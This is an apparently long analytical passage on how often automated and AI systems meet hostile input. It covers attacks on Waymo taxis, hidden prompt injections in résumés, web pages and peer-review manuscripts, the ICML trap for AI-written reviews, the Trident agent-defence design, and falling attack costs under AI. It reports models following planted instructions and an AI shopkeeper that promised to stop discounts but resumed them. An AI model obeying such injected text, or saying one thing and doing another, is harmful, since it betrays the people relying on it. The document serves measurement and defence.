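If being hit is 100,000 times as bad as saving a few seconds is good, stepping out is worthwhile only when q, the chance that the car doesn't stop, is below about 1 in 100,000. A pedestrian who thinks that 1 human driver in 1,000 is distracted will wait, but will step out in front of a driverless car if they think it fails to stop only once in a million times. The pedestrian's lower estimate of q is enough to explain the difference, without any change in their character or intentions.

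Millard-Ball adds the condition that the car must have room to brake. At 50 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 21 metres to stop, so stepping out 10 metres ahead of it is dangerous whether or not a human is driving. The Drive notes that pedestrians must also recognise the car as driverless, which Waymo's roof sensors make easy for now.

He expected this to slow traffic in dense city centres, with people crossing at will and cyclists riding in the middle of the lane. Other drivers could exploit the same caution by cutting in. Planners could respond with fences and stricter policing of jaywalkers, or give more of the street to pedestrians.

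So far, pedestrians stepping into the road have not brought driverless taxis to a standstill, and Waymo keeps adding cars. This is weak evidence against Millard-Ball's argument, because he was describing a city where nearly every car is driverless. In today's traffic, a pedestrian who confidently steps out in front of a Waymo may face a human driver in the next lane who might not stop.

Someone who steps in front of a driverless car to watch it brake is attacking it, but a pedestrian who crosses early to save time is not, because stopping the car is a side effect. The car brakes the same way for both, and the same injuries can follow if a passenger falls or another driver hits the car from behind. A safety case should therefore treat sudden crossings as ordinary traffic and expect them to become more common, even if it assumes that nobody means any harm.

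In *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, Stanford researchers Moore, Currano and colleagues (2020) call deliberate interference with driverless cars "griefing", a term from online games for harassing other players by using the rules in unintended ways. They preferred it to "bullying" because some of the behaviour was playful. To see how people react to a car with no driver, they fitted ordinary cars with fake sensors and signs reading "Driverless Vehicle", and hid the real driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat. Interviews and video suggest that most pedestrians believed the cars were driverless.

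In five such studies over four years and in three countries, the team observed ten instances of griefing, ranging from playful to aggressive. This is good evidence that strangers with nothing to gain will interfere with a driverless car, because the researchers watched all pedestrian behaviour instead of relying on complaints. It doesn't give a rate for a modern taxi fleet, because ten is a small number, the signs drew attention to the cars, and driverless cars were a novelty in those years. Moore and colleagues thought the behaviour might subside naturally but could not tell how long that would take. The Denver case shows that it had not fully subsided by late 2026.

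### An attempt at a rate

Stumpf puts Waymo's total at more than 270 million fully autonomous miles in early December 2026, growing by 4 million a week. Calculating an attack rate also requires the number of attacks, which is much harder to find because nobody publishes a full count of attacks on driverless cars.

Official data count crashes. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) takes 537 incidents involving automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025 from the US road-safety regulator, most of them damage to property. It calculates that the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles, but the 2025 mileage must be partly projected because the published industry totals it uses stop in May of that year. The incident counts do not separate deliberate acts from accidents, so the fall does not show whether attacks became more or less common. Westword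 similarly reports more than 1,600 collisions that led to police reports since Waymo's driverless launch in 2020.

Crash reports can also miss attacks entirely. California requires manufacturers to report "any collision that resulted in property damage, bodily injury, or death", as a reader notes in a comment on Schneier (2023), *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone*. Slashing a car's tyre, egging it, putting a cone on its bonnet or holding its bumper for ten minutes involves no collision in the usual sense. If a pedestrian dents a car by jumping on it, the incident might appear in the data, but it would be recorded like any other contact between a car and a person.

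Police records are incomplete in other ways. San Francisco police logged the attack on Watson's taxi only as "malicious mischief", a category that doesn't show that the target was a driverless car. Waymo refused to give Watson the video, and Barmann reports that the police cannot seek a warrant for it unless the company wants to press charges. In 2018, Waymo showed Chandler's police a video of the PT Cruiser but would not hand it over or ask for a prosecution. In Denver, the company counted at least 30 eggings, but its investigator reported seven to the police. Timing may explain part of the difference, since the investigator reported in October and the company's total dates from late November.

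The cases with a definite count still give a lower limit. From 2024 onwards, these are the Chinatown fire, the 17 tyre slashings, the four incidents in South of Market, the attack on Watson's taxi, the East Hollywood attack and the 30 attacks in Denver. They total 54, if the prosecutors are right about the two men they charged. Over 270 million miles, that is at least 0.2 attacks per million miles, or one every 5 million miles.

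At that rate, a car that drives 50,000 miles a year would be attacked about once a century, while a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would be attacked nearly every week. The true rate is higher, because the count certainly misses some attacks, but even the counted attacks are enough that the fleet's operator cannot claim nobody will attack.

The true rate is probably much higher than the recorded one. If an average ride is 5 miles, 54 attacks in 270 million miles is about one per million rides. Serve's chief executive put the rate for his delivery robots at just under one in a hundred trips, which is thousands of times higher. Small robots on the pavement are easier to kick, but a difference that large must be partly due to how attacks are counted. Serve's figure includes graffiti and people riding on the robots, whereas the 54 include only attacks that reached a court, a newspaper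 or an incident database.

### Many attacks by a few people

Attacks can also come in clusters, which an average per mile doesn't show. The San Francisco slashings all happened in less than 31 hours. IoT World Today reports five between 6:37 and 8:06 on the first evening, nine between mid-afternoon and 11 p.m. the next day, and three more shortly after midnight. An operator who expected about one attack a week and kept one spare car would have run out of spares on the first evening.

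Three men account for 51 of the 54 attacks, again assuming that the charges are true and that one person is behind all the eggings in Denver. The other three attacks involved a crowd, a pair of men and one man. The 54 attacks therefore represent only six attackers or groups of attackers, and the attack rate is the product of two quantities:

attacks per mile = attackers per mile × attacks per attacker

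Six attackers in 270 million miles is one per 45 million miles, with an average of nine attacks each. The table shows the predictions from the two ways of counting for the first million miles in a new city.

| | Attacks treated as independent | Attackers counted first |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of attacks | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of at least one attack | 18% | 2% |
| Average number of attacks, if there are any | 1.1 | 9 |

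The average is the same in both columns, but the operator should prepare differently for each. In the first case, it needs a little spare capacity everywhere. In the second, most new cities will see few attacks for a long time, and a few will have a serious local problem that the operator can largely solve by finding one person. Without the Denver man's attacks, the national total would have been 24 instead of 54.

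Local attack rates can also be far higher than the national average. Suppose Denver supplied 2% of Waymo's mileage in the roughly 12 weeks before the news broke. That would be about a million miles, and 30 attacks per million miles is 150 times the national rate. A safety case for Denver based on the national rate would greatly understate the risk of attack, while one for another city based on Denver's rate would overstate it.

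Repeat attackers also make the estimate much less certain than it looks. If the 54 attacks were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 0.15 to 0.26 attacks per million miles. Six independent attackers give a much wider interval, from one attacker per 123 million miles to one per 21 million, and that doesn't account for unreported attacks.

The number of attackers and the number of attacks also respond to different measures. Better relations with a city's residents and taxi drivers might reduce how many people start. Identifying an attacker quickly limits how many times that person can repeat the attack. Driverless cars have an advantage here, since their cameras recorded all 17 slashings, but the man they filmed in Denver remains unidentified.

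Crowds do not fit this pattern well. A crowd that burns several cars in one evening may never do it again, and arresting one member would not have stopped the others. An operator can reduce the risk from crowds by withdrawing its taxis when trouble starts, as Waymo did in downtown Los Angeles in 2025. It should therefore estimate this risk separately, perhaps per large gathering near its routes instead of per mile.

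### Data that would settle the rate

Waymo probably already holds most of the information, because its cars record their surroundings and it was able to count the Denver eggings itself. To turn such recordings into a rate, an operator would have to publish, for each city and month:

- every act that meets a definition of an attack fixed in advance
- an anonymous code for each attacker, so that readers can tell 30 attackers from one attacker who came back 30 times
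- whether anyone was in the car, how long it stood still and whether anybody got hurt
- miles driven and hours spent on city streets.

The hours a taxi spends on the road matter because attacks happen where people can reach the car. A taxi stopped for a minute at a red light outside a bar is exposed to far more pedestrians than one driving a mile on a highway. InsideEVs reported in late 2026 that Waymo had pulled its taxis off all US highways. That change should raise the number of attacks per mile even if people's behavior stays the same.

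Outsiders would also need to check the count, since the company benefits from a low one. Auditors could watch video of a random sample of unplanned stops and decide which ones somebody caused on purpose. If 1 stop in 100 is deliberate, a sample of 10,000 would contain 100 such stops, give or take 20, which is accurate enough to expose a serious undercount. If auditors also watched a sample of parked cars, they would catch some of the slashed tyres that don't show up in a sample of stops.

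In July 2026, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked for more "operational transparency" from Waymo after its taxis blocked streets on Independence Day. His letter was about traffic, but records of those stops would also show how many involved a person standing in front of the car.

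## How often AI software meets hostile input

The counts don't support a general rule that software in an office, a hospital or a chat window is attacked less often than a driverless taxi, which meets whoever is on the street. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that about 1 in 100 résumés contained hidden text meant to influence the screening software. That is close to the rate at which people kicked, rode or defaced Serve's delivery robots. Strangers who can't get into a locked building to reach a robot can still write something that the software inside will read.

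Hostile input can come from the user, from an outsider whose text the software reads, or from an insider with legitimate access.

### Users who test a chatbot

In March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and let it learn from the people who talked to it. Users got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. These users had nothing material to gain, and Raff and colleagues describe them as regular people looking for flaws. Today's chatbots generally don't learn from each message as it arrives, so a user who gets one to misbehave mostly affects only that conversation.

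The share of users who try to make an AI system fail is hard to estimate. In 2024, Zhao, Ren and colleagues released WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in return for sharing their logs. At least one of two automatic filters flagged about 10% of the users' messages as toxic. But most of the flagged messages were sexual, and someone who asks for an erotic story isn't necessarily trying to make the system fail. The service also required no account, which may have attracted people who wanted to hide what they were doing.

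Company reports give larger numbers but don't give them as a share of the total. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Users appealed 398,000 times, and the company reversed its decision in 42,000 cases. The number of bans is a poor measure of the number of attackers, because Anthropic also bans people for using its products in countries it doesn't serve, and one person can open many accounts. *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations and Protect 'Model Welfare'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that when Anthropic gave two Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations in August 2025, the company expected them to do so only in "rare, extreme" cases. The large number of bans is consistent with that expectation, because even a tiny share of a very large number of conversations amounts to many conversations.

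Whether a request is hostile also depends on what the system is for. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) sort requests into four classes: benign, out of scope, abusive (deliberately using an agent for something else) and malicious. Asking a security agent to analyse a hostile instruction is legitimate, but telling a travel agent to follow it is an attack. They tested automatic sorting on 887 examples and scored it with F1, a measure out of 100% that falls when a detector misses cases or raises false alarms. On out-of-scope requests, the sorting scored 8% when given only the agent's raw configuration and 76% when given an explicit profile of the agent's purpose. A count of hostile requests made without such a profile could easily include requests that are only off topic, or miss attacks by classing them as off topic.

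A better measurement is now possible. In February 2026, Anthropic began a pilot in which Claude reads a sample of real conversations and answers a fixed set of questions that outside researchers wrote. The researchers could ask whether the user was trying to make the system break its rules, but Claude's answers would have to be very accurate. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is hostile and Claude wrongly flags 1 in 100 harmless conversations, about 10 of every 11 flagged conversations will be harmless.

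### Colleagues who want a free snack

Employees may exploit an AI system even when their employer knows who they are. In 2025, Anthropic worked with Andon Labs to let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude, nicknamed Claudius for the project, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. By Anthropic's account, staff persuaded it to issue numerous discount codes and give away some items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius said it would stop offering discounts, but resumed within days.

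A similar machine did worse in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*. Joanna Stern reported in December 2025 that her colleagues persuaded it to cut its prices to zero. It gave away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 they had talked it into buying. Anthropic then added a second AI agent to manage the first, and the journalists overruled the manager with forged documents from an invented board meeting. The business ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

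The customers did gain materially, but amusement explains forging the minutes of a board meeting better than a free bag of crisps does. Customers weren't deterred by being identifiable, presumably because nobody expected a punishment. These trials can't be used to estimate how often people attack ordinary office software, because everyone knew the shop was an experiment and testing it was part of the fun. An employee who tricked the payroll system the same way would risk being fired. But the trials do show that people won't necessarily leave an AI system alone just because they are colleagues.

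### Job applicants and website owners

Hostile input from outsiders is the best measured, because their text often survives in files that researchers can search. Zhang and colleagues searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ for text that a computer can extract but a person can't see, such as white letters on a white page. They then used a language model to judge whether somebody had hidden the text on purpose. This method flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.03%. The true share may be higher, because the method could have missed some.

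If 1% of applications contain hidden text, an employer who receives 200 has about an 87% chance of getting at least one that does. Raff and colleagues happen to use the same rate of hostile inputs in their break-even example.

More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instruction to the software. Applicants hid lists of skills, made-up experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Some did so in 2019, before employers commonly used language models, probably to fool simpler keyword searches. In the dataset covering six and a half years, the share of résumés flagged stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants have grown wary of getting caught.

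These applicants want jobs, so the view that people attack for gain explains their behaviour well. It may also explain why the practice hasn't spread further. *ResumeShield* (2026) describes experiments in which hidden self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when candidates were about equally good and few cheated, but stopped working once cheating was widespread. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the hidden text in the résumés they studied got anyone hired.

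Hidden instructions are much rarer on the web as a whole. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for wording typical of prompt injection, checked the matches and confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. At that rate, an AI agent that read 100 randomly chosen pages a day would meet one about every three and a half years, but a company running 1,000 such agents would meet one on most days. Actual rates may differ because the search missed any attack with unusual wording and agents don't choose pages at random.

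Site operators themselves had placed 80.6% of the instructions, often in parts of a page that browsers never display. Another 17.6% were in material that third parties had supplied to a platform, such as job postings, and 1.8% were in user comments and similar contributions. As with the attacks on driverless cars, a few sources accounted for most of the total. All 9,676 pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million sites searched.

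The table shows the purposes of the instructions and of 3,312 more that the researchers found through two other search services. Some instructions had more than one purpose, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Share of 15,387 | Material gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% | Rarely obvious |
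| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% | Sometimes |
| Finding out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 20% | Rarely obvious |
| Replacing the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 17% | Unknown |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 10% | Usually |
| Stealing information | 13 | 0.1% | Usually |

About a tenth of the instructions have an obvious commercial or criminal purpose. Many of the rest look like protest or self-defence by people who don't want AI companies to copy their pages. An operator looking only for people who could profit from misleading a web agent would overlook most of these instructions.

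When Google scanned a public archive of the web, it also found mostly pranks and experiments by individual website authors, and few serious attempts at theft. But its count of malicious instructions rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive leaves out most social media, where strangers can post far more easily than on somebody else's website.

Most of these attempts probably fail. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, Khodayari and colleagues found that smaller models given a page as plain text followed the embedded instructions most often, at most 8% of the time. When the input included the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

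### Hidden instructions to scientific reviewers

Researchers need publications to get jobs and grants, so they gain a competitive advantage if a peer reviewer hands their manuscript to an AI system and it produces a favorable review. This incentive exists even though peer review looks cooperative, with researchers volunteering to judge other researchers' work.

In July 2025, Lin identified 18 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv that contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers (*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, 2025). Most demanded a positive review or a recommendation to accept. Three went further, listing strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin found no cases on four other preprint servers. The instructions were often worded almost identically, which suggests that authors copied them from one another.

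Some people defended the instructions as traps for lazy reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this because a real trap wouldn't need to benefit the author. It could, for instance, tell the AI to review a different paper. Authors may also have motives other than money and careers. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) describes inserting such instructions as a form of "revenge" by authors who suspect that a machine reviewed their work.

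The organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, set a trap that meets Lin's standard. They hid an instruction in every submission telling any AI system to include two particular phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They drew the phrases from a list of 170,000, so a human reviewer would almost never use both by chance. The trap caught 506 reviewers who had explicitly agreed not to use AI but used it for about 1% of the conference's reviews. The organisers rejected 497 papers as a result. They admit that the method catches only careless reviewers.

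Before the deadline, the organisers had found that most leading models followed their hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. This is far above the 8% that Khodayari and colleagues measured, probably because using two set phrases fits more naturally into writing a review than producing random numbers fits into summarising a page. The cruder instructions in the arXiv manuscripts may have had little effect. *Publish to Perish* (2025) reports a simple test in which a model didn't follow the order to leave out a paper's weaknesses. Its review was positive, but so was the one it wrote without the hidden text.

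The count of 18 manuscripts is a lower limit, and nobody knows how close it is to the true number, because authors can remove the instruction once the reviews are in. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that Nick Brown, who investigates errors in published research, found such an instruction in a figure in a preprint. The text was tiny and exactly the colour of the graph, and the journal version no longer contained it. In another case, the instruction was still in the paper when a biomechanics journal published it. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted the paper in November 2026 for breaching its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026).

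Courts have the same problem, which is less surprising because the parties are openly opponents. Masnick and Moody, in *prompt injection*, describe a litigant without a lawyer who was caught hiding instructions to AI in court filings in August 2026 and responded by hiding more.

### Sources that a developer declares trusted

Designers of AI agents have started to deal with hostile text by separating trusted sources from untrusted ones. *Trident* (2026), for example, splits an agent among three language models. One plans the work but never reads untrusted text, another reads that text but can't act on it, and the third writes the security rules using only trusted information. Ordinary software checks everything they produce.

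The planner can learn from an untrusted email only through answers with a fixed set of possible values, such as yes or no. The system limits these answers to a budget of β bits. It also limits signals that an attacker could send by making an action fail, to σ bits. An attacker can then choose among at most

2^(β + σ)

different courses of action. With three bits of answers and one bit of failure signals, that is 16. If both budgets are zero, hostile text cannot change what the agent does at all. The designers proved these limits and checked the proofs by computer.

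The proofs in *Trident* assume that the sources have been sorted correctly. An administrator may declare a source trusted "when no attacker can write to it", and the planner then reads it directly, with no budget. The declaration is about access, not motive, so anyone can test it by trying to write to the source.

It is easy to misjudge whether a source is free of hostile input. The user's own calendar could qualify, but many calendars accept invitations from strangers. A company's internal database of job candidates may be closed to outsiders and still be full of their résumés, about 1% of which contain hidden text. The administrator therefore has to ask who wrote the text as well as who can open the database today.

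*Trident* also trusts the user, which is reasonable for a personal assistant. But the journalists who emptied the vending machine were its users, so a system like this would have treated their requests as legitimate. Only a fixed rule, such as a minimum price, could have stopped them. Copty and colleagues don't trust users, but they assume that nobody has tampered with the company's own policies and settings. Both designs therefore still rely on somebody inside the organisation behaving well.

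### Errors that an optimiser finds

An input can do as much damage as an attacker's even if nobody means harm. This happens when a program searches for inputs that a learned model scores highly, because some inputs score highly only by mistake.

Suppose an AI reviewer's score equals a paper's true quality plus a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of half a point. An author asks a writing assistant for 100 versions of an abstract, all equally good, and submits the one that scores highest. The largest of 100 such errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the chosen version scores about 1.25 points more than it deserves. The author may believe that the assistant has improved the abstract.

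Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, deliberately searched for wording that would raise AI reviewers' ratings. A program reworded abstracts without changing the science or knowing which model would review them. On a 10-point scale, its strongest method raised the average rating by 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 points with GPT 5.4 Mini. It succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the first AI review had recommended rejection. Part of that second figure could be luck, because papers with unusually harsh first reviews tend to do better when reviewed again. The search took about five minutes and cost $1 for a ten-page paper.

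Gal calls this an attack, and in the experiment it was one. But it is hard to distinguish from ordinary editing, because an honest author who used the same program to polish an abstract would produce the same text. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a similar study, in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average.

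Developers create the same conditions when they train a language model against a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The training strengthens whatever the reward model overrates as well as what is good. The same could happen in a hospital that bought image-enhancement software whose maker had tuned it until the X-ray classifier gave more confident answers. Some of that confidence would come from the classifier's errors. Nobody would have attacked the classifier, but its inputs would no longer resemble the ordinary images in its tests, so the error rate in its safety case would no longer apply. Valentin's rule that there are no adversarial attacks without an adversary therefore needs an exception for systems whose inputs come from an optimiser.

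### Closed tools and missing records

Raff and colleagues expect attackers to be less interested in a model that a company uses only internally than in a customer-facing one, such as a fraud detector. This is plausible, and the counts of résumés, web pages and manuscripts don't contradict it, because all of that material came from outside. But it is a judgement about likely attackers, and nobody seems to have published a comparable count for tools closed to outside input.

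Many internal tools take in data from outside the company. An office assistant that only employees can use may still read emails and shared documents from other companies. Gavish (2026) warns in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that hostile text in such data may affect the assistant even without any input from the user. The X-ray classifier is much less exposed to this risk because it doesn't follow written instructions.

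Insiders can also do more through an agent than alone. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, describes a company agent with broader permissions than the people it serves. An employee who isn't allowed to open a file can ask the agent to fetch it, and so can a thief with the employee's password. Neither has to exploit a software flaw. Goel also tested a small agent built on GPT-5.1 without defences, and it followed instructions planted in project files in nine runs out of ten. The test shows what could happen after an attempt, but it doesn't measure how often people make one.

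Detecting no attacks is less reassuring for software than for a robot, because a kicked-over robot is easy to notice, while a successful hidden instruction produces a review or ranking that looks normal. If an internal tool handles 100,000 inputs and its monitoring detects no attacks, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 3 in 100,000 are hostile, but only if the monitoring would have caught every one. If it catches 1 attack in 10, the limit rises to 30 in 100,000. If nobody knows what share it catches, the operator can't set a limit.

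The operator can estimate that share by planting harmless test attacks and counting how many the monitoring detects, although real attackers may use methods the testers didn't think of. It also helps to keep the original inputs. Zhang and colleagues could find hidden text in résumés from 2019 because the files still existed years later. If a hospital keeps its classifier's results but deletes the images, nobody can search them for attacks later.

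## Whether an environment without attackers stays that way

A hospital that keeps every image and finds no sign of tampering has good evidence that nobody attacked its system in the past year. Its safety case also has to cover future years, and the three views disagree about how well that evidence predicts them. If people attack only for gain, the assumption that nobody will attack holds for as long as nobody benefits from attacking. Security engineers would not rely on that assumption even on the first day, and people who study robot abuse would add that strangers can start abusing a machine that hasn't changed.

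None of these views gives a fixed expiry date, but a rough calculation shows why there should be one. Suppose an environment can acquire attackers in four ways, each with an independent 5% chance of happening in any year. The chance that none has happened after t years is

0.95^(4t)

The chance that none of these changes has happened is 81% after one year, 54% after three and 36% after five. A developer who wants to be at least 90% sure that none has happened would have to reassess after about six months. For the developer to be that sure for ten years, the chance of each change would have to be as low as 1 in 380 a year. The 5% yearly chance used here is invented, and real changes often arrive together, but anyone who approves a system for a decade on a single assessment is implicitly assuming a chance close to 1 in 380.

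### Four ways an environment changes

A system can come to control something valuable while its software stays the same. For example, a program that reads invoices gains control of money when the company lets it release payments. In November 2026, India's computer emergency agency warned that AI-assisted attacks were abusing trusted business workflows to trigger unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). Banks have always attracted thieves, so this case is better evidence that such workflows attract attackers than that attackers arrive where there were none before. Prompt injection is clearer evidence of that change, since criminals took it up once AI agents could spend their users' money.

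Attacking can also become cheaper. Around 2011, criminals began renting out exploit kits, which are packages that find vulnerable computers and infect them. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) describes infiltrating a Russian market that offered them, which took more than six months of building a false identity. Renting a kit for a typical three-week campaign cost about $700 on average, while exploits sold separately cost about $3,000. Kit prices fell over time, and customers no longer needed to know how to write exploits.

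More people may gain access to the system, sometimes because the operator changes it, for example by letting patients upload their own images to the X-ray classifier. At one attack per million opportunities, the chance of an attack in a year was about 5% when only the hospital's 200 employees had access. Adding 200,000 patient uploads at the same rate would raise that to 22%.

Access can also widen without any decision by the operator. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that attackers using AI can find in minutes a forgotten key or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The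 owners of those systems could have listed everyone with a motive to attack them and still left out an AI company running a test.

Finally, a system can become a symbol in a dispute. The taxis that people burned in Los Angeles in 2025 had no part in the immigration raids that the crowds were protesting. The cars were no more valuable, easier to reach or easier to burn that week than before. A safety case based on any of those three facts would have missed the danger.

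### What a cheaper attempt does to the sums

The effect of falling costs is the easiest of the four to calculate. The dollar amounts here are illustrative. Suppose a successful attack yields $2,000 and each attempt costs $100. One attempt in 20 must then succeed, and if 1 target in 10,000 is worthwhile, the attacker needs signs 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among the rest, as in Herley's example. If automation cuts the cost of an attempt to $1, T, the break-even success rate, falls to 1/2,000, while d, the share of worthwhile targets, stays the same. The required ratio is then

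T/d = (1/2,000) ÷ (1/10,000) = 5

This ratio has a simpler meaning. Since T is the cost C divided by the gain G,

T/d = C ÷ (G × d)

and G × d is what an attacker would collect per target by attacking everybody, here 20 cents. At $100, an attempt costs 500 times the average takings, and at $1 it costs five times as much. Below 20 cents, the attacker no longer needs to choose targets at all.

Moderately good signs are enough to meet a ratio of 5. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* by Herley cites rates of 81.4% true positives and 10.5% false positives for appendectomy diagnoses, a ratio of about 7.8. The table shows what an attacker with equally good signs could earn from a million systems, of which 100 are worthwhile.

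| | $100 per attempt | $1 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate needed | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Ratio the signs must reach | 500 | 5 |
| Systems attacked | About 105,000 | About 105,000 |
| Total cost | $10.5 million | $105,000 |
| Takings | $163,000 | $163,000 |
| Result | Loss of $10.3 million | Profit of $58,000 |

At the lower cost, attackers can profitably attack 81 of the 100 worthwhile systems, along with more than 100,000 others that yield nothing. An attempt could still harm an operator whose system was never worth robbing.

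Cheaper attempts also make smaller targets worthwhile. A system that yields $50 is worth attacking if an attempt costs $1, but not if it costs $100. If 1 system in 100 yields $50, average takings rise from 20 to 70 cents per target, and the required ratio falls from 5 to about 1.4.

However, the fall from $100 to $1 per attempt assumes that a machine can do all the work. If $20 of each attempt pays for something only a person can do, such as visiting the building, the required ratio can't fall below 100. Costs after a success, such as finding someone to move the stolen money, reduce the gain instead. If they take half the $2,000, the ratio at $1 per attempt is 10. Automation also does little to help with physical attacks, such as holding a taxi's bumper.

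### Whether AI is making attacks cheaper

The evidence that AI is cutting these costs was mostly theoretical until the autumn of 2026. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues argued that language models would let criminals tailor attacks to individual users and find easy bugs in programs with only thousands of users. This would weaken the protection that a mall gets from using an unusual make of robot. They conceded that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a laboratory prototype that ran an extortion attack from start to finish for trivial model fees, and argues that attacking small victims would become profitable. Those fees don't include the cost of getting a real victim to pay.

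*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by the security company Mandiant. It concludes that most successful intrusions in 2025 still came from ordinary human and organisational failures, and that 2025 was not the year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks increase markedly since September. The agency described the tools as fast, exhaustive in their searches and cheap to run at scale. It also said that the tools exploited old weaknesses and that good basic security would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an intrusion against French websites that Google's security analysts believed was the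 first run by AI from beginning to end.

Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents in the same month. Four succeeded, and the targets included small and medium-sized companies, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). This fits the prediction about smaller victims, though criminals also attacked small companies before they had AI. Four out of five is probably not the true success rate, because the victims came forward voluntarily and companies are more likely to notice attacks that work. The Swiss agency also found that the number of AI attack tools freely available online had nearly doubled since October.

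An attempt now fairly clearly costs a criminal less, but none of these sources measures that cost, so nobody can say whether it has fallen tenfold or a hundredfold. NCSC's annual review, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient but won't change their goals much. A developer can therefore be right about what attackers want but still misjudge which targets they will consider worth attacking.

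### Many attempts, each one different

Cheap attempts needn't succeed more often just because there are more of them. A computer worm tries the same trick on a system again and again, so a defence that stops it once will usually stop it every time. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, a paper for a workshop on the economics of security, asks what happens if AI makes each attempt different. If every attempt has to get past n defences and has a chance p of getting past each one, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

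L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

In Lohn's example, a system has ten weak defences that each fail 43% of the time. If attackers make five attempts, the chance of a breach is about 1 in 1,000. If they make five million, 17 more defences of the same quality would keep the chance that low. A tenfold increase in attempts requires only about three more defences, because each attempt has to get past every defence to succeed.

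This is encouraging for a company that can use several layers of defence, but much less so for a system with only one. If a single filter stops 999 in 1,000 hostile inputs, the chance that at least one gets through is 0.5% for five attempts and 99% for 5,000 different attempts.

Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that a defence stays broken once they have found a way through it. The defender's hope is then to notice them before they finish. If u is the chance that an attempt goes unnoticed and there are A attackers, the chance that at least one gets through undetected is

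L = 1 − (1 − u^(n(1−p)/p))^A

With 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, a 5% chance of noticing each attempt, and 100,000 attackers, the chance that at least one attacker gets through unnoticed is just under 5%. If cheap tools raise the number of attackers to 10 million and the defences stay the same, that chance rises to 99%. Five more defences bring it back down to about 3%. A safety case can remain valid through such a change with modest extra work, but only if somebody keeps it up to date after approval.

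The learning model is probably closer to current practice, since the Swiss agency says AI agents switch methods when defences respond. But in both models, defences fail independently. In a real company, one stolen administrator's password may get past several at once, so a network with 15 security products may have far fewer than 15 independent defences.

### Attackers who put off new work

The best evidence that attackers are slow and selective comes from *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021), which studied attacks that the security company Symantec recorded on more than a million computers over up to three years. When two attacks on a computer were 1,000 days apart, the second used the same exploit as the first in about 20% of cases. New exploits should have replaced old ones quickly if attackers used every weakness available to them. An earlier version,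 *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, estimates that attacks through new weaknesses took more than two years to outnumber repeats of the old ones.

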